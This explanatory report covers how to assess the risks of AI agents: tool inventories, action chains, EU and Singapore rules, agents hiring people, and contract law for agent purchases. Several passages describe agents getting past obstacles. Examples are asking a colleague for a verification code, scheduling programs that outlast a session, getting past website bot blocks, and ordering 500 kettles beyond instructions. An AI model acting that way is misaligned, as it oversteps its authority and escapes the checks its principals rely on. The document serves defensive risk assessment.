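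Half a million dollars is the most the shop could lose in a day, and the expected loss is much smaller. If 3 percent of cases end in an undeserved refund averaging $30, the shop loses $9,000 a day. The maximum is still useful because the manager can compare it with the loss the shop could survive. If it is too high, she can cap automatic refunds at $20,000 a day and send any further requests to staff.

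The calculation covers only direct loss, so it leaves out harm to the customer who got a shock. The assessor can work out how bad that harm could be in a different way. If the agent mishandles the customer's complaint, the result is roughly the same as if nobody at the shop had read it, and the kettle stays in use. That is bad enough to justify a separate filter that sends any message mentioning shocks, smoke or burns to a person. But the assessor can describe the worst case, and the agent has no tool that would make it much worse.

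### The same steps with the general agent

The manager can describe the general agent's purpose in the same words, "resolve complaints about orders". Its operating conditions are much harder to state, because they include every website it opens and everyone who replies to its emails. A car's sensors can detect heavy rain, but a web page containing instructions planted for visiting agents may look like any other page. The manager could restrict the agent to twenty approved sites. She could then test that domain, but the agent would lose much of its generality.

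The next step, listing the actions, fails because nobody can list all their effects. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) then has no complete list to work through. An analyst can write "sends the wrong email" in the first column, but that could mean anything from misspelling a name to making a job offer by mistake.

The manager can complete more of STPA because it starts with losses, which she can name without knowing how the agent might cause them. The shop could lose more money than it can afford, customers' addresses could become public, a faulty product could injure someone, or the shop could break the law. She gets stuck when she has to identify unsafe control actions. For the action "run a command", the analysis produces "runs a command that publishes customers' addresses", which only repeats the loss. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues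 (2026) apply STPA to agents but deliberately limit the analysis to agents built for a particular task. They consider general-purpose agents difficult to secure because precise safety requirements are hard to write for something with such a wide scope.

The shop can still limit some effects. A $2,000 daily card limit caps what the agent can spend on the card, but not what it orders on invoice or promises a supplier by email (which may or may not legally bind the shop). It also doesn't cap the loss from publishing the addresses. The assessor therefore has firm figures for a few kinds of loss but no figure for the total.

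Testing also has a different purpose for the general agent. The assessor can check in a few attempts whether the refund agent's software refuses a request for $50.01, but she tests the general agent to estimate what the model tends to do. The manager must accept or reject the agent based on that estimate. She may reasonably accept it, but she can't compare the worst case with the shop's bank balance, as she could for the refund agent.

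### A test to apply before choosing a method

An assessor can save herself a lot of trouble by checking first whether the fixed-action method applies. It holds if:

1. she can list every action the agent can take;
2. each action has a worst effect that she can state, alone and in combination with the others, whatever the model decides;
3. no action gives the agent new actions.

An error's effects can be limited and still be unacceptable. A steering error in a self-driving car can at worst cause a fatal crash, so the manufacturer still needs evidence of how rarely such errors happen.

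The condition about new actions is easy to overlook. An agent fails this condition if it can install software, open accounts, run code it has written or ask people to do things. Doshi and colleagues mention that some people envisage agents finding their own tools on an open market. An assessor's list of everything such an agent can do could be out of date within a day.

Suppose the shop replaces the refund agent's templates with a tool that sends any email the model writes to any address. The agent still has four tools and looks as narrow as before, but nobody can now state the worst effect of an email, which might promise every customer free kettles for life. The agent can also act through the people it emails, for example by ordering 500 kettles from a supplier or persuading a freelancer to do something it has no tool for. Restricting the tool to the customer's own address would remove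 most of the new actions, but the agent could still promise free kettles.

Doshi and colleagues use an even simpler example, a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and the appointment clashes with a work meeting. The user agrees to move the meeting, and the agent emails colleagues about the change and includes details of the appointment. Nobody attacked the system, and each tool did what its developers intended.

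| Agent | Complete list of actions | Worst effects bounded | No new actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent with templates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refund agent with free-text email | In name only | No | No |
| Calendar agent | In name only | No | No |
| General agent | No | No | No |

An agent that fails the test can sometimes be repaired. For the calendar agent, Doshi and colleagues use STPA to derive two requirements: emails must not reveal private reasons for a change, and everyone attending must be told of the change promptly. They turn these into rules about which data may enter an email and which tool calls must follow others. Software outside the model would check each call before it ran. It would block some sequences, require others, allow the safe ones and ask the user about the rest.

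They tested the idea in Alloy, a language for modelling and checking software designs, by searching every sequence of steps up to a set length. The search quickly found a leak without the rules but found none with them. The rules still let the agent reschedule a meeting and notify the participants. This is good evidence that the design is sound, but they hadn't yet built the checking software for a real agent. The guarantee also depends on every piece of data carrying the right label, so the rules wouldn't protect a private appointment marked "public". A rule about private data also wouldn't stop the shop's agent from promising free kettles, and the shop would do better to bring back the templates to prevent that.

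### Rules built on intended purpose

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, starts with what the system is for, as a conventional assessment does. A system counts as high-risk if it is a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of such a product, or if its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruitment and law enforcement. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the EU's legislators and the Commission set these classes by assessing risk in the abstract, which leaves part of the concrete assessment to the companies that provide or use the system.

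*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that an agent's class depends on where people apply it, not on how it is built. The shop's two agents do the same job, so they would normally fall in the same class, however much their action sets differ. Human supervision doesn't change the class either, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, because it doesn't change what the system is for.

A general agent has no single purpose to assess. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) propose that if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose would be taken to include them, and the system would count as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) welcomes the "much-needed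 clarity", since a general-purpose agent's uses are hard to determine in advance.

The guidelines make it clearer who must follow the high-risk rules, but not how to assess an agent whose uses nobody can list. A provider of a high-risk agent must also assess reasonably foreseeable misuse, which for a general agent is about as open-ended as its possible actions. A provider that carefully excludes every high-risk use can keep its agent out of the high-risk class, even if the agent is still capable of all of them.

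Suppose the shop's manager asks the general agent to rank applicants for a warehouse job. Nobody has given the agent a new tool, but recruitment is a high-risk use. If the provider had properly excluded recruitment, the shop might have changed the system's intended purpose and taken on the provider's legal obligations. The refund agent couldn't have caused this problem because it can't receive or rank applications.

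The European Commission published the guidelines as a draft for consultation. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The high-risk obligations don't apply yet, because an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

The Act also has separate duties for general-purpose AI models, on which companies build agents and other products. These duties weren't in the Commission's first draft and took effect on 2 August 2025, according to *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026). They can apply alongside the high-risk rules. The most advanced models have additional duties because of their "systemic risk". *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way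 to meet these additional duties.

Their chapter on safety and security comes closer to addressing what an agent can do. Providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must consider a model's propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (what its setting allows it to do) as well as its capabilities. Affordances depend on the tools the model can use and how closely people oversee it.

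That is the right thing to examine, but the duty falls on the company that made the model, which can't know that a particular shop will give the model a payment card. The chapter doesn't apply to the manager, who does know about the card. The four risks are also much larger in scale than anything likely to go wrong with a kettle.

### Singapore's questions about range and reversibility

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has written guidance for organisations in the manager's position. It launched this framework for agents in January 2026, and the current version dates from May and was updated in June. According to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

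Under IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), organisations judge how severe a failure could be by considering whether the agent can change data or only read it, whether it has a few set tools or a wide range of actions, and whether its changes are easy to reverse. An agent can easily undo a change to a meeting time, but it can't recall an email to another company, and a sale or contract may create further obligations. Other factors, such as autonomy, the complexity of the task and exposure to untrusted websites, affect how likely a failure is.

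These questions distinguish the shop's two agents, whereas the EU's list of uses doesn't. The refund agent can take only a narrow range of actions, and the irreversible ones have small effects. The general agent can take a wide range of actions, including many that nobody could undo. But the answers only rank the agents and don't establish an upper bound on the general agent's worst effect. IMDA leaves each organisation to decide whether the risk remaining after its precautions is tolerable.

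One of IMDA's case studies shows how a company can turn the questions into decisions. Dayos, a business software company, replaced its IT help-desk system with an agent. It scored every type of request by the severity of a mistake, whether the action could be undone, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent now handles about 60 percent of requests by itself, including password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 percent, it suggests a fix that an engineer must approve. It isn't allowed to handle the remaining 10 percent, such as security changes. The case study gives no error rates, so it isn't evidence that the arrangement is safe. But it suggests that the assessment was manageable because Dayos could list the types of request and decide in advance what the agent may do with each, much as the fixed-action method does with tools.

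### Can existing risk management be extended?

IMDA thinks that established principles still apply to agents, though organisations have to translate them into practice, and that the risks are familiar from ordinary software and language models. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) takes a similar approach to groups of agents, with a toolkit for analysing problems such as failures that cascade from one agent to another. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to a tool that relies on a language model and finds hazards in the surrounding system, including an unlogged model call and a report emailed with unresolved errors. An assessor could look for faults like these without predicting everything the model might do.

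The best argument for extending existing methods is that some of them work without a complete list. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* collects strategies that don't require estimating probabilities, such as making a system stronger than it needs to be, designing it to fail safely, and dividing it into compartments so damage can't spread. If the shop gives the general agent its own bank account with $2,000 and no overdraft, the agent can't take more than $2,000 of the shop's money from it between top-ups, even through a scheme nobody imagined.

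Sceptics can reply that a compartment only contains the losses that pass through it. A separate bank account, for example, doesn't limit the harm an agent can do with customers' addresses or a promise to a supplier. Someone still has to think of those dangers before they can build barriers against them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel raise a related problem for regulators. Rules that match safeguards to risk assume that someone can adequately sort systems by risk, but an agent's risk profile changes whenever it gets new tools or a new setting. They suggest reassessing agents regularly, for each deployment.

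The sceptics seem right that these methods can't certify a general agent the way they can certify the refund agent, because they put no limit on some losses. But they are still worth using alongside other measures. The manager should keep the $2,000 account even though it doesn't protect the addresses, because it caps one kind of loss. She can prevent another by keeping the customer database off the agent's computer, and save her testing time for the harms she can't cap.

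## Listing what an agent can do, directly and through others

The manager can't list everything the shop's general agent could do, but even a partial list helps her decide which losses to cap and what to test. The agent can do at least what is on the list, but she can't conclude that it is unable to do something just because the list doesn't mention it.

The procedure has three steps:

1. List the agent's tools, along with every login, key and card it can use. Sort them by what they do, how far they reach and what is at stake.
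2. Ask of each action what further actions it makes available. Add those to the list and ask again, until nothing new turns up or a real obstacle stops the chain.
3. Record each obstacle and the evidence that it holds.

The first step is to identify the agent's direct actions, which it can take with what it already has. The second is to identify its indirect actions, which require a new tool, account or service, or somebody's help.

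### Sorting tools and logins

In January 2025, the US standards agency NIST and its AI centre, CAISI, held a workshop where about 140 experts discussed how to classify agents' tools. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, published that August, sets out two classifications, one of which sorts tools by purpose. Perception tools gather information, for instance by searching a database or the web. Reasoning tools, such as calculators and planners, help the model work something out. Action tools change something outside the model, and there are seven types: logging in, operating a computer, running code, using other software (such as a calendar), moving physical equipment, contacting people, and dealing with other agents.

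The other classification combines what a tool may change with where it works. A tool may be read-only, able to write within limits, or able to write freely, and its surroundings may be trusted or untrusted. The refund agent's order lookup is read-only, and its refund tool can write within limits, both inside the shop's own systems. An agent with full control of a computer on the open internet can write freely in untrusted surroundings. Workshop participants also suggested classifying tools by other properties, including whether their effects are reversible and how easy those effects are to observe. Both properties are worth adding as columns in the manager's list if she has room.

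Her first page for the general agent might look like this:

| Item | What it does | Reach | Stakes for the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Reads and acts | Any website | High, since it can use every saved login |
| Command line | Reads, calculates and acts | Any file or service the computer can reach | High if customer records are among them |
| Email account | Reads and acts | One mail service, but anyone with an address | High |
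| Payment card | Pays | Any seller that accepts it | Up to $2,000 a day |
| Saved supplier login | Gives access | One company's website | Orders go on the shop's monthly invoice |

She shouldn't rely too much on the labels. Email connects to a single service, but its effects are no more confined here than they would be for a refund agent with free-text email. Reading email also carries risk, because many websites confirm a new account by emailing a link, so an agent that can read an inbox can often open accounts.

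### A count of 177,000 public tools

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorts tools this way on a very large scale. It covers tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. Developers publish these tools in packages called MCP servers, each of which usually connects to one service or kind of environment.

Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidates. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped remove those that weren't real servers or didn't describe their tools, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, created between November 2024 and February 2026. The same model then labelled each tool as perception, reasoning or action, using the CAISI categories. It also labelled each server as confined (tied to a particular service) or open (giving access to something such as the whole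 web or a computer), and each tool received its server's label.

To estimate use, Stein collected monthly download counts from two public software libraries, which had figures for 3,854 of the servers. These are the shares over the whole period:

| Kind of tool | Share of tools (%) | Share of downloads (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 50.6 | 31.7 |
| Reasoning | 13.4 | 3.3 |
| Action | 36.0 | 64.8 |
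| Confined environment | 85.7 | 54.6 |
| Open environment | 14.3 | 45.4 |

Most published tools are confined to narrow environments, but open-environment tools get a disproportionate share of downloads. Over the 16 months, action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of downloads, and open-environment tools from 41 to 50 percent. The two trends are connected, since 94 percent of open-environment server downloads were of servers that could act, mostly by operating a browser or running code. Among companies' own servers, action tools also rose, from 21 to 71 percent of downloads. If these figures reflect real use, more and more agents resemble the shop's general agent.

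Downloads are an imperfect measure of use because they count installations, not calls. A tool that nobody used after installing it counts as much as one that an agent calls all day. A company that sets up a fresh virtual computer every night may download the same server hundreds of times, while one that keeps a stored copy downloads it once. Tools that run on the provider's own machines may need no download. Stein also had to assume that each installation of a server meant one use of every tool on it. Each installation of a server with nine action tools and one search tool therefore counts as nine uses of action tools, even if its users only search.

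The open-or-confined label is less reliable than the action label. For the three purposes, human experts agreed with the model 81 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.7. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.) For open or confined, six experts who each labelled 100 servers agreed with the model 72 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.3, which researchers usually call "fair". That 72 percent isn't impressive, because two people who each labelled 80 percent of servers "confined" at random would agree 68 percent of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$).

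Use is also very concentrated. Thirteen servers account for 79 percent of the downloads from one of the two libraries, so a few wrong labels could shift the totals. Anyone who doubts the 45.4 percent figure could check those thirteen by hand in an afternoon. The growth in action tools seems fairly robust to such errors, because agreement was better and the change was large. The exact share of open tools is less certain.

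Stein rated the stakes of each tool using O\*NET, a US government database of occupations that includes a survey asking workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. Each tool got the rating of the occupation it supports. Most action tools supported medium-stakes work such as systems administration. Finance was the main exception, and the number of servers that handle payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This method is sensible for rating 177,000 tools, but the manager shouldn't copy it, because she knows which files a tool can edit and the method gives a file-editing tool the same rating whether the file is a lunch rota or the shop's price list.

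### From one action to the next

The second step can be written compactly. Let $L_0$ be the agent's direct actions, and let $E(L)$ be everything that the actions in a list $L$ make newly available. Then

$$L_{n+1} = L_n \cup E(L_n),$$

and the assessor stops when $L_{n+1} = L_n$. For the refund agent she stops at once, because looking up an order or refunding $40 gives it no new tool. Passing a case to a person might look like an exception, but the tool forwards only the customer's own message, so the agent can't choose what to ask for.

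Suppose the manager gives the general agent the harmless job of having a customer's faulty kettle collected from her home. The agent can't carry a parcel, but it can open a courier's website in its browser and fill in the form for a new account. It then opens the courier's confirmation email and clicks the link. Finally, it uses the account and the payment card to book a collection, and a driver picks up the kettle the next morning. The agent has caused a physical act through three ordinary steps on a computer.

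The courier account that lets the agent collect the kettle also lets it send a driver to any address the courier serves and have any parcel the courier accepts delivered to anyone. The assessor should list and consider this broader ability instead of writing "collects the kettle".

She then records what could stop each step. With invented findings, the entries might look like this:

| Action | What it makes available | Obstacle | Evidence that it holds |
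|---|---|---|---|
| Open a courier account | Bookings, an address book, a help chat | Code sent to a mobile phone | One courier of the three she tried asked for a code |
| Pay for a collection | A driver at any address in the area | $2,000 daily card limit | The bank declined a test payment above the limit |
| Have the driver move a parcel | Delivery of goods to anyone | Courier's rules on weight and contents | The published terms; she hasn't checked how strictly drivers apply them |
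| Hire a freelancer | Errands a courier won't do | Price, and the freelancer's willingness | None yet |

The phone code is an obstacle at one courier, but the agent can use a different courier. It could also email a colleague to ask for the code the courier has just texted them, and the colleague would probably send it. The assessor therefore has to ask whether an obstacle blocks every way of achieving the effect or only one.

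Obstacles also differ in how long they last. A bank's spending limit holds until someone at the shop or the bank changes it. An identity check holds as long as the service enforces it and nobody at the shop helps the agent pass it. Lack of skill may last only until the next model update. Lack of time is nearly as unreliable, because an agent whose sessions end after an hour can't wait for the driver but may be able to schedule a program that checks the delivery tomorrow.

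If the assessor of a general agent counts every action separately, she will never reach $L_{n+1} = L_n$, because there is always another courier. It helps to count effects instead. A second courier adds nothing new, but a freelancer who can go inside the customer's house adds a good deal. She can also work backwards from the losses she most wants to prevent, as in STPA, and look for a chain that leads to each. She still has to decide when to stop, and it would be honest to note on the list where she stopped because she ran out of time rather than because she found an obstacle.

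### Hiring people

An agent that can hire individuals has a much wider choice of physical acts than one that can only use courier firms. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that an agent which hires people through platforms such as Upwork gains all of a person's physical abilities, including driving, moving objects and dealing with others face to face. These abilities seem to belong on the list of what the agent can do, though "gains" is a little strong because the person hired can refuse, make mistakes or never turn up.

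The website RentAHuman launched in February 2026 to let AI agents hire people. Workers list their skills and location, and agents can find them through a software interface, according to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*. The work includes making deliveries, taking photos and attending events, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. The Decoder thought the site was probably a joke.

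*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 public listings, collected on 20 February, in which people and agents sought human workers. The median price was $25 per worker, so cost is barely an obstacle for an agent with a $2,000 card. Ninety-nine listings, including one for an urgent physical delivery, came through channels meant for software. The number posted by agents acting alone could be higher or lower, because a person can post through a software channel and an agent using a browser would look like a person. The site's labels didn't help workers tell which posters were agents, since they described the poster as human in 300 of the 303 listings.

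*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found 981 listings by 31 May, all but one on RentAHuman. Of the 779 that advertised a real task, 48.5 percent asked for physical action and 37.1 percent wanted a photo as proof, which an agent could use to check work it can't see. Seventy-two had a label that identified the requester as an agent or bot, or as linked to one. Three quarters of these asked for physical action, compared with 44.7 percent of listings with a human label. But the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, 30 were for research fieldwork, and nobody had verified the labels.

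It is less clear how often such a listing leads to completed work, because YeckehZaare observed only the advertisements. Requesters had cancelled 531 of the 981 listings, and two rival sites were almost empty. A reporter who offered his services for two days earned nothing, according to Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026). The assessor should still put "hires a person for a physical errand" on her list, mainly because couriers, cleaners and locksmiths already take online bookings from anyone who can fill in a form and pay.

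Workers will sometimes refuse a harmful request, but Mehta and Deshkumar point out that they see only the description of their own task, not its purpose. A driver collecting a box can't know whether the customer agreed to part with it. An assessor can reasonably record a worker's judgment as an obstacle to errands that look harmful, but it is a weak obstacle to errands that look ordinary.

### Agents that write their own tools

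An agent with a command line can also make tools. If the shop has 300 returns in progress, the general agent could write a short program that checks every parcel each morning and emails any customer whose kettle is late. That program would not be on any list the manager made beforehand.

Writing a program doesn't by itself give the agent any new permission, because the program runs with the files, network connections and logins the agent already had. It mostly adds speed and persistence. The program can send 300 emails in a minute, and it may keep running after the agent has finished. An assessor who had recorded "would take too long" as an obstacle would need to remove it. If the agent can use a command line, she can't list every program it might write, so she should list what any program run from there could reach.

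Stein looked for signs that AI coding agents had helped create the MCP servers, including credits in the code's history, settings files for coding agents and contributions from known AI accounts. The share of new servers with such signs in their first month rose from 6 percent in January 2025 to 62 percent in February 2026.

In most cases a programmer probably decided to build the server and used a coding agent to write it, so these figures don't show that agents are equipping themselves. Some of the rise may come from coding agents leaving clearer traces than they used to. Stein's method also misses help that leaves no trace, such as text that a programmer copied from a chat window. In a check on 197 code collections, commercial detection software judged that AI had written the introductory document in 85 of them, and Stein's method had flagged only 24 of those 85. The software examines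 documents while Stein's method examines the development history, but the true share of AI-assisted servers is probably higher than the measured one.

The increase shows that tools have become easier to make, which makes the assessor's list go out of date faster. Stein acknowledges that counting public tools will stop being useful if agents build their own as needed, because those tools would never appear in a public library.

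### Where lists go wrong

A list of effects is more useful than a list of tools, though it is easy to list tools by mistake. The manager can block or test for "can publish a customer's address on a public website", but she can do almost nothing with "browser, email, command line, card". Stein makes a similar point about regulation, arguing that a tool that transfers cryptocurrency has a clear risk profile, whereas a browser can download either a file the user needs or malware.

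Assessors also overlook logins that nobody deliberately gave the agent. Stein gives the example of ChatGPT, which could reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser with the user's login, or by running code with an access key. Removing the dedicated tool leaves the other two routes open. If the shop's manager sets up the general agent on her own laptop, the browser may already be signed in to the supplier, the shop's social media accounts and the payroll service. This access won't appear in the agent's settings, so she has to open the browser the agent will use, see where it is signed in, and then search the computer for stored keys. It is safer to start with an empty user account and add only the logins the job requires.

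Finally, a list goes out of date. The number of public MCP tools grew from about 4,900 to 177,000 in the 13 months to February 2026. If a courier adds same-day van hire to its website, or a supplier raises the shop's credit limit, the general agent can do something new even though nobody at the shop has changed it. The manager should date every entry and review the list whenever she changes a tool, a login or the model. She should also review it every few months, because other companies won't tell her what they have changed.

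### What an outsider can learn about a finished product

So far the manager has been able to inspect the agent herself. If she buys a finished product, its developer has much of the information she needs. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what developers had made public about 30 widely used general-purpose agents by 31 December 2025. The researchers didn't test the agents. They filled in 45 fields for each product from websites, documents and demonstrations, then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only four companies sent substantive comments.

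They graded autonomy from L1, where the user directs the work and makes the decisions, to L5, where the user only watches. (This scale differs from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's.) The last column gives the share of eight safety-related fields for which they found no public information.

| Type of product | Number | Typical actions | Usual autonomy | Safety fields with no information (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
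| Chat | 12 | Tool calls; in some products, editing files and running commands | L1–L3 | 44 |
| Browser | 5 | Clicking, typing and navigating on web pages | L4–L5 | 60 |
| Business workflow | 13 | Updating customer records and other company data | L3–L5 once running | 66 |

Twenty of the 30 products supported MCP, so customers could add tools that the developer had never seen. The business products tended to have narrower action sets. The browser agents had open action sets and high autonomy, and two of them, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, gave users no easy way to step in before the agent finished. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation of the Comet agent itself and no outside testing of it.

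Comet was typical in this respect. For 25 of the 30 products, the researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23 they found no information about outside testing. A system card is the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. Only four products (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had one that covered the agent and not just the underlying model. Nine reported capability test scores. A buyer could therefore more easily find out how well some agents perform a task than what they do when a task goes wrong.

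Some of the companies marked "No information found" probably tested their agents carefully and kept the results private, and some will have published more since. But when a company publishes nothing, an outside assessor can't tell whether it was careful. A report on the underlying model can't substitute for tests of the agent, because it doesn't cover the tools, permissions and instructions that the developer has added.

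A website's block on automated visitors may not stop an agent. In the Index, six of the 30 products presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, and the makers of Browser Use advertised its ability to get past systems that block bots. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, so that a website could verify where they came from and decide whether to let it in. Unless the manager has tried the particular agent on the particular site, she shouldn't count the block as an obstacle or treat the chain as closed.

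When customers configure an agent themselves, even the developer doesn't have the full list of what it can do. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze agents as a joint product, where HubSpot can't foresee every setting in which customers will use the agents and customers can't inspect the model. If the shop bought such an agent, the manager would know about the supplier login and the payment card, and the developer would know how the agent behaved in its own tests, if it ran any. She can ask for those results before she buys. If the developer won't share them, she has to fill in the "evidence" column herself by running the agent with the tools and logins it will have.

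## Payments, contracts and other acts with legal effect

The manager's list of what the general agent can do includes opening accounts, placing orders and hiring people. Any of these can leave the shop owing money or bound by a promise, so she needs to ask three questions about each:

1. Can the agent perform the act?
2. Does it have authority, meaning the legal power to bind the shop?
3. If it acts without authority, who is bound, and who pays for any harm?

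The answers often differ. Suppose she tells the agent to replace one broken kettle, and it uses the saved supplier login to order 500. The agent could do this because the supplier's website accepted the order. On any sensible reading of her instruction, it had no authority to buy 500 kettles. But the supplier received an ordinary order from the shop's account and may already be packing it, so the shop may well have to pay.

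The law differs between countries, and courts have decided very few cases about AI agents. The rules below are mostly American, and most of them probably have exceptions.

### Authority when the agent is a person

In agency law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, use the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, to explain how an agent gets authority. Actual authority covers what the principal told the agent to do, plus whatever the agent reasonably understands those instructions to include.

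Desai and Riedl describe a boss who hands an assistant an urgent document at 3 p.m. and wants it in an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The boss picks up the phone before the assistant can ask how to send it. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the post office $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant probably had authority to do this, since the matter was urgent and the boss gave no other directions. The test is whether the assistant believed, and could reasonably have believed, that the boss consented to the expense.

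An act can bind a principal even if she never authorised it. If she makes someone her purchasing manager, and a supplier reasonably concludes that he can buy stock, his orders normally bind her even if she privately told him to buy nothing. Lawyers call this apparent authority. If he had neither actual nor apparent authority, she normally isn't bound unless she approves the purchase afterwards. If she doesn't approve it, the supplier can usually claim against him personally, because he implied that he had authority he lacked.

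That last remedy doesn't work with software, because the shop's agent has no money of its own for a supplier to recover. A language model also can't agree to a legal relationship, and it is unclear what it would mean for one to believe something "reasonably". Laws on automated contracts therefore mostly avoid these questions by treating the software as its user's tool.

### Contracts that nobody has read

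The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means used to start an action or respond to messages without review by a person. Under section 14, two electronic agents can make a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or saw the terms. The Massachusetts General Court enacted this rule in the same words in its own *Section 14*.

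A party can't escape a contract merely by saying that no human intended it at the time. According to the Act's official comments, the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and under the comments, the acts of her electronic agent count as hers. A purchase order is attributed to her whether she typed her name on it, an authorized employee typed it for her, or her computer sent the order automatically when stock ran low.

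Unlike the stock-ordering computer of 1999, the general agent doesn't follow preset rules. In their comments, the drafters suggested that AI might one day let electronic agents act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and that courts could then interpret the definition accordingly. The definition is broad enough to cover the general agent, but it is still uncertain how a court would treat an order that nobody had in mind when instructing the agent. The Act also leaves a good deal to ordinary contract law, including what the terms are and whether a mistake undoes the deal.

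The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025), which the United Nations body for international trade law adopted in July 2024, deals with unpredictable software more directly. It expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems, which may respond differently to the same input. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take such actions, and she can't disown it solely because the outcome was unexpected. To identify that person, a court may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action.

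A model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. The Commonwealth has drafted its own model law to help its members adopt this one and other recent UNCITRAL texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

UNCITRAL separates attribution from liability. Attributing the order for 500 kettles to the shop establishes only that the order wasn't the software's own. Whether the shop must pay depends on other law, though UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a business using an automated system bears the risk of what the system produces. Its rules don't displace agency law or stop the shop from claiming against the company that supplied the agent.

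### Getting out of a mistaken order

The model law has an optional article for unexpected actions. The supplier can't rely on the order if the shop could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the shop didn't expect it. If the shop normally buys 20 kettles at a time, a supplier should be suspicious of an order for 50,000, but might take an order for 500 as preparation for Christmas.

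Under the first condition, a careful assessment can weaken the shop's position. If the assessor tests the agent and records that it sometimes orders too much, the supplier could use her report to argue that the shop should have expected such orders. She should still test it, because an untested agent is worse, but the shop can't then deploy it unchanged and count on this article to cancel its bad orders.

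Under the American Act, a customer who types 11 instead of 1 while ordering kettles from the shop's agent can avoid the order if the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also notify the shop promptly, take reasonable steps to return the kettles and not have used or benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms of sale, but the right doesn't apply if the shop adds a confirmation screen.

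The official comments limit the rule to an individual's error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent, so they don't support applying it to an agent's own mistakes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes the rule more broadly, as letting individuals avoid transactions made by purchasing agents if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error. If the shop's own agent orders 500 kettles by mistake, that is a system error under the comments. The general law of mistake then applies, unless the parties had agreed on a procedure for detecting errors and only one of them followed it. Under the general law, the shop has the best chance of getting out of the order if the supplier had reason to know of the mistake.

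The provider's contract may also make the manager responsible for what the agent buys. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that providers use such terms, and notes that a court might refuse to enforce one that shifts all responsibility to the user. The manager should read the terms before she gives the agent a card.

### The Air Canada refund

An agent can cost its principal money without making a contract or a payment. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two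 full-price tickets and applied within a week, and the airline refused.

The tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that:

- Air Canada owed a duty of care;
- what it said was untrue or misleading;
- it had been careless in saying so;
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it;
- this caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It reasoned that the chatbot was part of the website, and that customers had no reason to think one part of the website more accurate than another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

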